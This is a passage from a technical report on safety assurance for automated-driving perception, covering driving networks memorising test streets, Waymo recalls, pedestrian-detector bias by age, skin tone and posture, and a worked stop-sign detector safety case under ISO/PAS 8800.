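Ego-MLP has no view of the road and cannot recognise a place, so its loss of 1.5 points roughly indicates how much the change of training data matters on its own. The larger losses of the other networks suggest that they had memorised streets. Two further results support this. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a training drive in the original division had passed the same spot in the same direction, but only 0.7 points elsewhere. The version trained on the original division also mapped roads outside the view of its sensors almost as accurately as visible ones, which it could hardly have done without training data from the same place.

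The averages understate the effect on safety, because most of the loss came from scenes in which the network failed completely, for example by leaving the road. For DiffusionDrive, the share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

Comparing each version on its own test set would have hidden much of the loss in generalisation. LTF scored 80.7 on the original test set and 80.4 on the new one, but the drop was only 0.3 points because the two sets contain different scenes. Researchers have to test both versions on the same scenes to measure the loss.

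Studies disagree about how far this finding extends. An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found that DrivoR did no worse on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. They concluded that memorised places were unlikely to explain how well such networks drive. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on original recordings, and both networks lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one point in the other cities. The studies used different networks and images, and Poh and colleagues did not test whether the effect persists in re-rendered scenes. Their evidence is convincing for scores on recorded drives, which most published comparisons report.

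A robotaxi that always drives in the same district may legitimately benefit from knowing its streets. But a test score that depends on this knowledge is weak evidence of how well the robotaxi would drive on other streets, and the knowledge becomes a hazard when roadworks change the layout.

Performance can drop more when a driving network is used in another country. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the SparseDrive network only on data from Boston and tested it there and in three districts of Singapore, where traffic drives on the left.

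| Test area | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

Some of the difference may come from harder roads in Singapore, and the Boston figures may overstate performance if training and test drives share streets. *CityGen* (2026) proposes a test that would help to separate these causes. It compares two networks in Boston, one trained only on Singapore data and the other on data from both cities. Since the test scenes are the same, harder roads cannot explain a difference in the networks' scores.

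Developers can adapt a network to a new city. In the SparseDrive test, a method that adjusts the network during driving removed only 10% to 36% of the increase in displacement error. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) moved driving software from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, and adapting it without any recordings of local drivers worked clearly better than using it unchanged. *RoCA* (2025) instead changed the training in the original city, which improved an end-to-end network's performance in a new city even before adaptation. Adjusting a network during driving creates a new problem for assessors, because the network on the road is no longer the one the manufacturer tested.

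Foundation models are large networks trained on very broad data and then adapted to a task. They may generalise better because their training data cover more of the world, but their generalisation is also harder to test. If the data include street images from the internet, a manufacturer may be unable to show that the test streets are not among them. Success on other tasks also cannot replace tests of the finished driving system, because adapting the model to driving changes its parameters.

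Waymo's recall for freeway construction zones shows how a problem can return in a different form in another place. Six times in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking closed ramps. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The measures taken after Phoenix were evidently not enough for the Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and began resuming it on 25 June with new software.

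### Waymo's school-bus recall

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In its explanation to NHTSA, the company attributed this to something other than the network not having learned to recognise school buses.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo left the cause field blank but described the defect. The cars had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this method, the software could classify a car that was stopping or had already stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to get out of the way while the stop arm was still out.

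The feature had been in earlier software without causing this behaviour, so the problem came from combining it with the new forecasts. Testing either part separately could easily have missed the problem. Millions of miles driven with earlier releases provided no evidence about the combination, because it did not yet exist.

Waymo distributed the release widely in mid-September and later identified an event on 22 September as the first of its kind. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall on 2 December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, so comparing crash rates would not have revealed the defect, even though a child could have been crossing in front of any of these buses.

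In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had been an adequate remedy (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). Most of the incidents under review took place after Waymo said it had finished the update. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six.

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Better forecasts of other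 road users would not have prevented this, so a count of violations alone cannot show whether the software update worked.

*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited. It would be more useful to know how many stopped school buses the cars have met since the last software change. If they had met 3,000 and waited correctly at every one, the failure rate would be below about 1 in 1,000 encounters.

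### What an assessor asks for

An assessor first needs to know how the test data differ from the training data. Collecting the two sets on different drives is not enough. The manufacturer should report how many test scenes lie close to a training scene, as Poh and colleagues did, and give separate results for streets and cities that are not in the training data. It should also record every time developers used the test data and what they changed afterwards.

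For the coverage argument, the assessor needs the list of conditions in the ODD, an explanation of where it came from, and the number of independent encounters for each important condition. Test drivers' logs of unusual events are a good check on the list. If many recent events fit none of its entries, the list is not ready. If the evidence comes from simulation, the assessor should ask for which conditions the manufacturer compared the simulation with real tests.

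After an update, the manufacturer should identify every function that uses the output of the changed component and test these functions together. In Waymo's case, this would have meant testing the new forecasts with the feature for priority vehicles at a stopped school bus.

Whoever reports the statistics should state which unit they treat as independent, such as a drive or an encounter, and count only data that apply to the current software. A manufacturer might report 40,000 failure-free hours against a target of one failure in 10,000 hours.

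| Hours | Share of the test |
|---|---|
| 40,000 | Total in the manufacturer's report |
| 12,000 | Driven with an earlier release that used a different detector |
| 10,000 | Repeated runs of recordings that are already in the total |
| 18,000 | Independent hours with the current release |

The remaining hours show only that the failure rate is below 3/18,000, or one in 6,000 hours, so the manufacturer has not yet met the target. If 90 of those hours were at night in heavy rain, the failure rate in those conditions is known only to be below one in 30 hours. The manufacturer could drive more in those conditions, stage dangerous encounters on a test track, or exclude heavy rain at night from the ODD.

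## Bias in who and what the network misses

A network with a low overall failure rate can still fail often in heavy rain at night or with one group of people, such as children. Engineers call this bias, although the word has three other meanings in the field.

### Four meanings of bias

A camera system might estimate a pedestrian's distance from the person's height in the image, assuming that everyone is 1.7 m tall. A 1.2 m child standing 20 m away looks as tall as a 1.7 m adult 28 m away, so the system would place the child about 8 m too far from the car.

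| Meaning of bias | In the example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic error (the statistician's meaning): what remains of an error after averaging many measurements | A hundred more images of the child would give the same 8 m error | Correct the estimate |
| Unrepresentative data: a dataset whose mix of cases differs from the road's | The developers tested only in business districts, met few children and never noticed the error | Collect data in other places |
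| Bias in the bias–variance trade-off: error from a model that is too simple for the task | The system cannot take a child's proportions into account, however many children the data contain | Use a more flexible model |
| Unequal error between groups | The system places most adults roughly correctly and most children too far away | Depends on the cause |

The trade-off in the third row comes from a standard formula:

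expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Variance measures how much the output changes when developers train the model on a different sample. For this child, and ignoring noise, the fixed-height rule has a bias of 8.3 m and no variance, so its expected squared error is about 69 m². A flexible network trained on only a few children might have a bias of 1 m and a variance of 16 m², for an expected squared error of 17 m². More images of children would reduce the network's variance but would not reduce the fixed-height rule's error.

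ISO/IEC TR 24027, the international technical report on bias, defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. Treatment includes perception and prediction, so bias in this sense is close to unequal error. The report lists unrepresentative data as one source of bias, alongside human habits of thought and engineering decisions.

Automotive safety work mostly uses "bias" in the same way. Burton lists "equal distribution of errors across input classes" among the guarantees a safety contract can contain. The classes need not be groups of people, so a detector that misses motorcycles more often than cars is also biased. The extent to which biased data affect safety is an open research question, according to Ullrich and colleagues.

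### Group miss rates behind an average

The overall miss rate is an average of the groups' miss rates, weighted by each group's share of pedestrians. For example, a detector could miss 1% of all pedestrians but 8% of a group that makes up 5% of them.

| | Pedestrians | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Everyone else | 9,500 | 60 | 0.6% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

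The group makes up 5% of pedestrians but accounts for 40% of the detector's misses, so the detector misses its members about 13 times as often as other pedestrians. An update could raise the group's miss rate while lowering the overall rate. For example, if the group's rate rose to 10% and everyone else's fell to 0.4%, the overall rate would drop to 0.88%.

A group's miss rate can be no higher than the overall miss rate divided by the group's share of pedestrians. With an overall miss rate of 1%, the limit is 20% for a group that makes up 5% of pedestrians and 100% for a group that makes up 1% or less. If wheelchair users are that rare, the detector could miss every one of them and still have an overall miss rate of 1%.

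### Studies of skin tone, age and sex

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) made an early comparison of pedestrian detection by skin tone. They used BDD100K, a dataset of street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and grouped pedestrians as lighter-skinned (types 1 to 3) or darker-skinned (types 4 to 6) on the Fitzpatrick scale, which predicts how easily skin burns in the sun. They tested eight versions of two common detectors on 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

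| Intersection over union required for a match | Average precision, lighter skin | Average precision, darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| 0.75 | 67.1% | 55.9% |

The detectors found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. Boxes that fail only the stricter overlap test may still be accurate enough for braking. If the correct box is 40 pixels wide and the detector draws one of the same size 10 pixels too far to one side, the intersection over union is 0.6. For a person 50 cm wide who fills the correct box, that is an error of about 12 cm.

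The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculated that average precision for the darker-skinned group was accurate only to within 17 percentage points, a margin larger than the gap they found. Confirming a gap of 5 points would have required about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. All eight versions showed a gap at the stricter setting, but they processed the same 487 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate samples would be.

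*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), published in a journal in 2025 as *Bias Behind the Wheel*, made a much larger comparison. It tested four general object detectors and four specialised pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from BDD100K and two European datasets. Two people independently labelled 20,115 pedestrians as children or adults and 16,070 as male or female. For skin tone, the team used 3,513 existing labels from Wilson and colleagues.

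The skin-tone result changed greatly between versions of the paper, while the other two hardly moved. These are the differences in miss rate, averaged over the eight detectors:

| Groups compared | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Women and men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| Darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |

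Two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced almost all of the original skin-tone gap. In the first version, each missed 39% of darker-skinned people but 8% and 11% of lighter-skinned people. The average gap for the other six detectors was 0.2 percentage points. In the latest version, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss at most about 5% of darker-skinned people at every level of image contrast, so the original figures for these two detectors were probably wrong. The remaining gap of 0.44 percentage points is not statistically significant.

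King's College London had already publicised the earlier result in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*, which added that the skin-tone gap grew in low contrast and low light. The headline was too broad, because the team tested publicly available research detectors, not the software of any driverless car.

The evidence of bias by age is much stronger. In the latest version, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. In the first version, the detectors missed children more often in all 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and the difference was significant in 30. These miss rates are far too high for a production car, so an assessor cannot use them to estimate how often a particular car misses children, but they show that a range of detectors share the same weakness.

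*WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds sex and ethnicity labels to a dataset of faces, reports that earlier studies disagree on whether face detectors favour men or women but agree that the detectors tend to miss darker-skinned people more often. This is relevant to cameras that watch the driver, but it is weak evidence about pedestrians because their faces often cover only a few pixels.

### Size, lighting, posture and occlusion

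Children may be harder to detect simply because they are small. Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected pedestrians tended to have smaller bounding boxes, which fits this explanation. Engineers can test it by comparing children and adults who are equally tall in the image. In the following invented results, the detector detects both groups at the same rate at each size.

| Height in the image | Miss rate for adults and children | Share of adults | Share of children |
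|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels or more | 2% | 70% | 20% |
| Under 100 pixels | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| All sizes | 4.4% for adults, 8.4% for children | 100% | 100% |

Size in the image accounts for the whole detection gap between children and adults here, so a sharper camera would probably help more than extra images of children. This explanation does not reduce the risk to children, though. Engineers have to assess that risk by comparing a child and an adult at the same distance from the car, where the child appears smaller.

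Lighting can also hide part of a gap. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed children more often than adults, by 22.45 percentage points in day images and 25.48 in night images, but by only 20.14 overall. The overall gap was smaller because about a quarter of the adults but only about an eighth of the children appeared in night images, where the detectors missed more people of every age. If the adults had had the same mix of day and night images as the children, their overall miss rate would have been lower and the gap wider.

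Detectors missed women and men at nearly the same rate by day, but at night they missed women more often, by 3.37 percentage points. Darkness alone cannot account for this gap, since the women and men were in the same conditions, but differences in clothing, height in the image or distance from the camera might explain it.

In rain, three of the four specialised detectors no longer had a statistically significant age gap. The small number of children in the sample explains this better than a reduction in bias, which Li and colleagues suggest as a possibility. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that there were only about 20 of them. For one of the three detectors, PRNet, the gap grew in rain, from 20.4 to 21.7 percentage points, and lost significance only because the sample was so small.

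In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined posture and occlusion in 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. They calculated each person's posture from labelled joint positions and tested eight detectors, which missed an average of 22.5% of people at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Harder to detect | Compared with | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 points |
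| Straight elbows | Bent elbows | 4.9 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 points |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 points |
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 points |
| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | The same feature visible | 4.7 points |

When the team excluded everyone 110 pixels tall or less, all the posture gaps kept their direction and changed by less than 1.5 points on average, so small size does not explain them. The result for side views matters most for safety, because a car usually sees a person crossing its path from the side. The effects of hidden joints overlap, because an obstacle that hides an ankle often hides the knee too.

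Occlusion can also widen the age gap. A 1 m high bonnet on a parked car leaves the top 70 cm of a 1.7 m adult visible (41% of the body), but the top 20 cm of a 1.2 m child (17%).

Engineers can rarely change one characteristic of a pedestrian in real images while keeping everything else the same. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, therefore used the CARLA simulator to vary pedestrians' skin tone, body size and sex in different amounts of fog and darkness. They tested only one detector, DETR, and found that skin tone and body size affected detection, but that the effects depended on which people were in the scene. Simulation separates causes better than street images do, provided the simulated skin, clothing and light are realistic.

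### Dataset imbalance

Developers often attribute unequal error to a lack of training examples. A representative dataset can still be imbalanced. If 3% of pedestrians on the road are children, a representative set of 20,000 pedestrians contains only 600 children. Developers can correct the imbalance by adding more examples of children to the training set.

A small group can be at a disadvantage because the network has fewer examples to learn from, and because training minimises the total error over all examples, which gives the group less weight. The BDD100K training set has about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people with usable labels, so the lighter-skinned group can have up to 3.5 times as much influence on the total.

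Wilson and colleagues tested the effect of weighting alone by making errors on darker-skinned people count three times as much during training, without adding images. At the stricter setting, average precision rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points. Results varied by up to 3 points between training runs, so the narrowing could be due to chance.

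Li and colleagues checked for imbalance by removing up to 80% of the adults from their test data, and the age gap remained. The large number of adults in the test therefore did not cause the gap. The team never retrained the detectors, so imbalance in the training data could still be a cause.

Rarity does not fully explain which people detectors miss. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' data, people with straight elbows outnumber those with bent elbows by three to one, yet the detectors missed the straight-elbowed people more often. A bent arm may produce a more distinctive outline. The rear view was the least common of the three views of pedestrians but the easiest to detect. Similarly, *WIDER-FAIR* reports that image classifiers tended to do worse on darker-skinned people and women, regardless of how researchers had balanced the data.

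Additional training can also reduce one gap and widen another. Khoshkdahan and colleagues further trained YOLOv12-S, a general detector, on a pedestrian dataset. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the gap between people with their legs together and people with their legs apart fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points, but the gap between side and rear views rose from 7.7 to 11.5 points. Developers therefore need to retest every group after each attempt to improve detection of one.

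### Reflective clothing and automatic braking

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested complete cars instead of research detectors. In its *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, all 2023 models, drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore black, white, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, similar to those road workers wear. The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average with low beams.

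| Car | Light on the crossing | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, so the technology of the time could do the task. Moving reflective strips help human drivers recognise a walking person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down at all for them.

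The sample was small. One failure was 2% of the Subaru's runs, which implies about 50 runs per car, about 12 of them with the strips. Even so, if the runs were independent, a system that brakes for the strips in one run out of four would have only a 3% chance of failing all 12. The result is therefore good evidence about these two cars with this dummy, but not about other models or real safety clothing, which is usually orange or yellow.

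The failures fit three of the properties that safety engineers examine, and the engineers' next step depends on which property they classify the failures under. IIHS says the cause is unclear. Kidd and Spivey (2024) suggest in their paper on the tests, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, that the hardware may be insufficient or the algorithms "too brittle".

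| Label | Reason for using it | How engineers could check | Remedy if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | People in reflective strips get less protection than people in black | Compare results for more kinds of clothing and more wearers | Depends on the cause, but engineers must show that the difference has shrunk |
| Poor robustness | Light from the strips may overexpose the image and hide the body's outline | Repeat the run with a different camera exposure or dimmer strips | Change the camera or its exposure, or add another sensor |
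| Poor generalisation | The training data may contain few people in moving strips at night | Add such images, retrain, and test with different people and clothing | Collect and label more images of road workers |

Bias describes which people face a higher risk, and robustness and generalisation can help explain why. A manufacturer that considers only bias might collect thousands of images of road workers that are already ruined by a badly exposed camera. If it considers only poor robustness, it might fix the camera without checking which other people its tests left out. The problem may also lie outside the network, for example in a filter that classifies bright reflections as road signs and discards them. Engineers would need the camera images and the network's outputs from the failed runs to find the cause.

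Some failures in the table are not cases of bias. With low beams and no light on the crossing, the Honda did not slow down, whatever clothing was tested. A comparison between groups would show no unfairness here, because the car performed equally badly for everyone.

The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in IIHS's earlier night-time evaluation, where the dummies always wore black shirts and blue trousers. That rating was a poor guide to how the car would respond to other clothing. In past research, IIHS found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, where clothing and lighting matter most.

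### Whether unequal error is a safety defect

A group that exceeds the tolerable risk is plainly a safety problem. The harder case is one in which every group meets the acceptance criterion but some face much more risk than others. For example, the criterion might allow one dangerous miss per million encounters, and a car might miss 0.1 adults and 0.9 children per million. Burton's list of guarantees includes an equal distribution of errors but gives no argument for it. One can be built from four premises:

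1. *The car's developers know that children face nine times the risk that adults do.* Tests by group can establish this, subject to the usual uncertainty about whether the test represents the road.
2. *They can reduce the children's risk at reasonable cost without raising anyone else's.* This is an engineering judgement. The adults' lower risk suggests that improvement is possible but does not prove it.
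3. *An acceptance criterion sets the highest tolerable risk. It does not excuse a manufacturer from removing smaller risks when it can do so at reasonable cost.* This is a value judgement.
4. *A known risk that a manufacturer ought to remove, but leaves in place, is a safety defect.* This is a definition.

If the premises are true and the manufacturer does nothing, the children's extra risk is a safety defect, even though both groups meet the criterion.

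Most disagreement will probably be about the third premise. A manufacturer could reply that a risk classed as "tolerable" must actually be tolerable, or the criterion has no purpose. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how the manufacturer set the criterion. The principle "as low as reasonably practicable" already contains the third premise, but a fixed limit, such as one derived from the lowest natural death rate, does not.

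A deeper objection is that the argument doesn't depend on inequality. If adults and children both faced 0.9 dangerous misses per million, and a cheap remedy existed, the same premises would imply that this risk is a defect too. The difference between the groups only helps engineers notice that a remedy may exist. To show that inequality is wrong in itself, the argument needs another premise about fairness, such as that nobody should impose a much larger risk on some people than on others without a good reason.

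This premise is defensible. Pedestrians did not choose to be involved with these cars, and children cannot change their size. The risk also falls repeatedly on the same people, because every car with the same software has the same weakness, whereas human drivers make mistakes but do not all share one weakness. A child who encounters 10,000 of these cars would have a 0.9% chance of at least one dangerous miss, compared with 0.1% for an adult.

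Critics can raise three practical objections to a duty of equal error:

- *Equality can make everyone worse off.* A manufacturer could close the gap by making the detector miss more adults. In one of Li and colleagues' checks, Cascade R-CNN missed 27% of children and 5% of adults, while PRNet missed 61% and 44%. PRNet has the smaller gap but is worse for both groups. The four-premise argument avoids this problem because it requires a lower risk for children, not a smaller gap.
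- *Some differences are physical.* Children will always cover fewer pixels than adults at the same distance. This limits what the network can achieve, but the car can compensate, for example by driving more slowly near schools.
- *The money might prevent more harm elsewhere.* If the same budget could prevent two dangerous misses of children or ten of adults, spending it on the children would leave more people at risk in total. There is no technical answer to this objection. It depends on how much extra weight people at higher risk deserve.

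The argument is therefore convincing where a reasonable remedy exists and the manufacturer has committed itself to reducing risk as far as practicable. In other cases it rests on the premise about fairness, which engineers cannot settle by testing. A manufacturer can make its position explicit by adding two limits to the safety contract. If λ_g is the failure rate for group g, they are

λ_g ≤ 1 − AC for every group g

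|λ_g − λ_h| ≤ δ for every pair of groups g and h

The first applies the acceptance criterion (AC) to each group separately, and the second limits the difference between groups to δ. The manufacturer must then justify δ as it would any other target, and discrimination law may impose further duties.

### Choosing groups and sample sizes

An assessor should ask for each group's miss rate, its margin of error, and the number of independent people or encounters it is based on. The smallest group limits how precise a comparison can be. The miss rate of 43.89% for 591 children has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way, compared with 0.6 points for the 19,524 adults. Adding another 20,000 adults would barely improve the comparison. For the 70 or so children in the night images, the margin is about 11 points.

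Small failure rates require much larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two miss rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, engineers need roughly this many people in each group:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For miss rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300, and for 0.1% and 0.2% it is about 23,500. If a report gives "no significant difference" for a smaller sample, the test may have had little chance of detecting one, so the assessor should ask how large a difference it could have detected.

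The manufacturer must also explain its choice of groups. Good reasons for choosing a group include a physical cause of error (such as small size, an unusual outline or reflective clothing), frequent exposure to traffic (as with road workers) and a higher risk of injury. In the accident model described earlier, an 80-year-old hit at 50 km/h is about six times as likely to die as a 40-year-old, so equal miss rates would still leave the older person at much greater risk. The same reasoning applies to objects, such as rare classes of road sign.

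Engineers should choose the groups before they see the results. If they compare 40 pairs of groups that do not really differ, about two will appear to differ significantly by chance. Combinations also matter, because a detector may find children by day and adults at night but miss children at night. The manufacturer should prioritise combinations with a plausible cause of failure or severe consequences.

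The labels limit what a comparison can show. Li and colleagues included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion, and Wilson and colleagues used only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. People whose skin tone the labellers could not determine were also excluded. These exclusions make the labels more reliable, but they remove many of the distant, partly hidden and poorly lit people whom detectors are most likely to miss. To test those cases, a manufacturer can stage encounters with participants or dummies whose characteristics it already knows.

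Tests should also use the confidence threshold set in the car. In tests by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate with no threshold was only 0.4 percentage points higher for people seen from the side than for people seen from behind. At a threshold of 0.75, the gap was 4.1 points. Pathiraja and colleagues propose comparing the average confidence of correct detections between groups. If it is lower for one group, raising the threshold will probably remove more of that group's correct detections.

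The pedestrian studies count misses in single images, but the assessor needs results for whole encounters. For each group, the manufacturer should report how often the car detected the person too late to stop, at the speeds and distances in its operational design domain (ODD).

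## A stop-sign detector assessed on every attribute

A detector must meet its targets for error, robustness, generalisation and bias with one set of data and one trained network. Hawkins published a worked example of this for BSI in January 2025. It applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that recognises road signs for a self-driving vehicle in Britain, and covers stop signs in the most detail.

The example illustrates a method and is not the safety case of a real car. Hawkins states that it does not address every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800, and that it follows one pass through a process engineers would normally repeat many times. It also leaves hardware faults and conventional software errors to other work. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) describe the same example at greater length in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* and add the step of installing the network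 in the vehicle.

### From missed signs to test targets

Hawkins starts from the number of stop signs that the vehicle may miss in 1,000 miles. Engineers compare this with the number of stop signs it will meet, which gives the tolerable probability of missing any one of them. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they then work out how many detections the vehicle needs, and how early, to stop without braking hard. This leads to three safety requirements:

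- The detector must find stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which a sign is within 80 m.
- Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The reported position must be within 1.2 m of the true one. Otherwise the vehicle might brake on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit.

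Hawkins translates these into two requirements that engineers can test on the network. The mean average precision for stop signs must be at least 0.90, and it must stay at or above that level across the conditions in this table.

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Angle of glare | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
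| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

### Data from German roads

The data consist of about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, all from German roads. The developers set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal tests. Hawkins then checks the data against five requirements.

| Data requirement | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera took them, but its performance is comparable and the resolution is identical |
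| Images show only signs found on UK roads | The developers removed signs that do not apply in Britain |
| Each box encloses the entire sign, even if part of it is hidden | Labellers received training, and reviewers checked a random sample |
| Every sign in the British regulations has the same number of images | The developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
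| The data include every viable combination of conditions | Too few images showed heavy rain, so the developers added synthetic ones |

Simple mathematical models produced the synthetic fog, and generative AI produced the synthetic glare and rain. People checked a random sample of the AI-generated images.

### Choosing and verifying the network

The developers use YOLO, a common object detector, and start from the parameters of a network used in a self-driving truck. They train many candidates and keep those that meet both targets on the internal test data. From these they select a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that any candidate with fewer misses has more false detections, and vice versa. Several candidates can be Pareto-optimal, as in these invented results.

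| Candidate | Missed stop signs | False detections per 1,000 frames without a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 9 |
| B | 3% | 4 |
| C | 4.5% | 2 |
| D | 4% | 6 |

The developers can rule out candidate D because B misses fewer signs and makes fewer false detections. The choice between A, B and C depends on how the vehicle responds to each kind of error. B is preferable to A only if avoiding five false detections per 1,000 empty frames is worth missing one more sign in every 100. Hawkins requires the developers to log the reasons for their choice.

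The independent verification set, unlike the training data, is deliberately unbalanced. It contains extra images from the extremes of the condition table and of combinations that are hard for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where no real images of these cases exist, the verification team alters other images.

Fog is a particular concern, and the aim is for the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. Hawkins uses a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which adds uniform haze to an image:

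new pixel value = (1 − ε) × original value + ε × colour of the haze

The perturbation level ε runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (nothing but haze). A binary search finds the level at which the network's output first becomes wrong. For the selected network, mean average precision is at least 0.90 for ε up to 0.5.

### The assurance argument

Hawkins presents the argument as diagrams that link claims to evidence. The usual notation, Goal Structuring Notation, has separate symbols for a claim, the strategy for splitting it into smaller claims, the context in which it holds, an assumption, a justification and a piece of evidence. The diagrams follow AMLAS, a process from the University of York that produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The developers of SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking demonstrator, used the same process.

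The top claim is that the sign detector satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment. It depends on these five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The two machine-learning targets capture the three safety requirements | Expert review or simulation | The safety analysis of the vehicle identified the right requirements |
| The data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete | Checks of the five data requirements | German street scenes resemble British ones closely enough |
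| The developers chose and trained the network appropriately | Development log and internal test results | What the network learned in the truck suits the new vehicle |
| The network meets its targets on data it has not seen | Verification results, including the haze test | Synthetic haze has the same effect as real fog |
| The network still works after installation | Integration tests and monitoring on the road | Cameras, computers and roads stay as the developers expected |

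Paterson and colleagues state the first assumption explicitly and supply the fifth claim. The other assumptions are implicit in the example.

An argument of this kind can also include assurance claim points, which mark the links that need their own justification. The table of contents of ISO's August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 lists examples of these points for an assumption, a step of reasoning and a piece of evidence.

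### Analysis of the requirements

The following objections come from an analysis of the example's figures, partly in light of other research; Hawkins does not raise them. The first step is to check which of the five safety properties the requirements cover.

| Property | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Detection rate, false detections, position | Runs of missed frames |
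| Unpredictability | Rejection of images that are too dark or noisy | Calibration, and signs unlike those in the training data |
| Robustness | Six conditions | What "low", "medium" and "high" mean in numbers |
| Generalisation | Representative images and an independent verification set | Results from British roads |
| Bias | Equal numbers of images | A limit on differences in error between signs |

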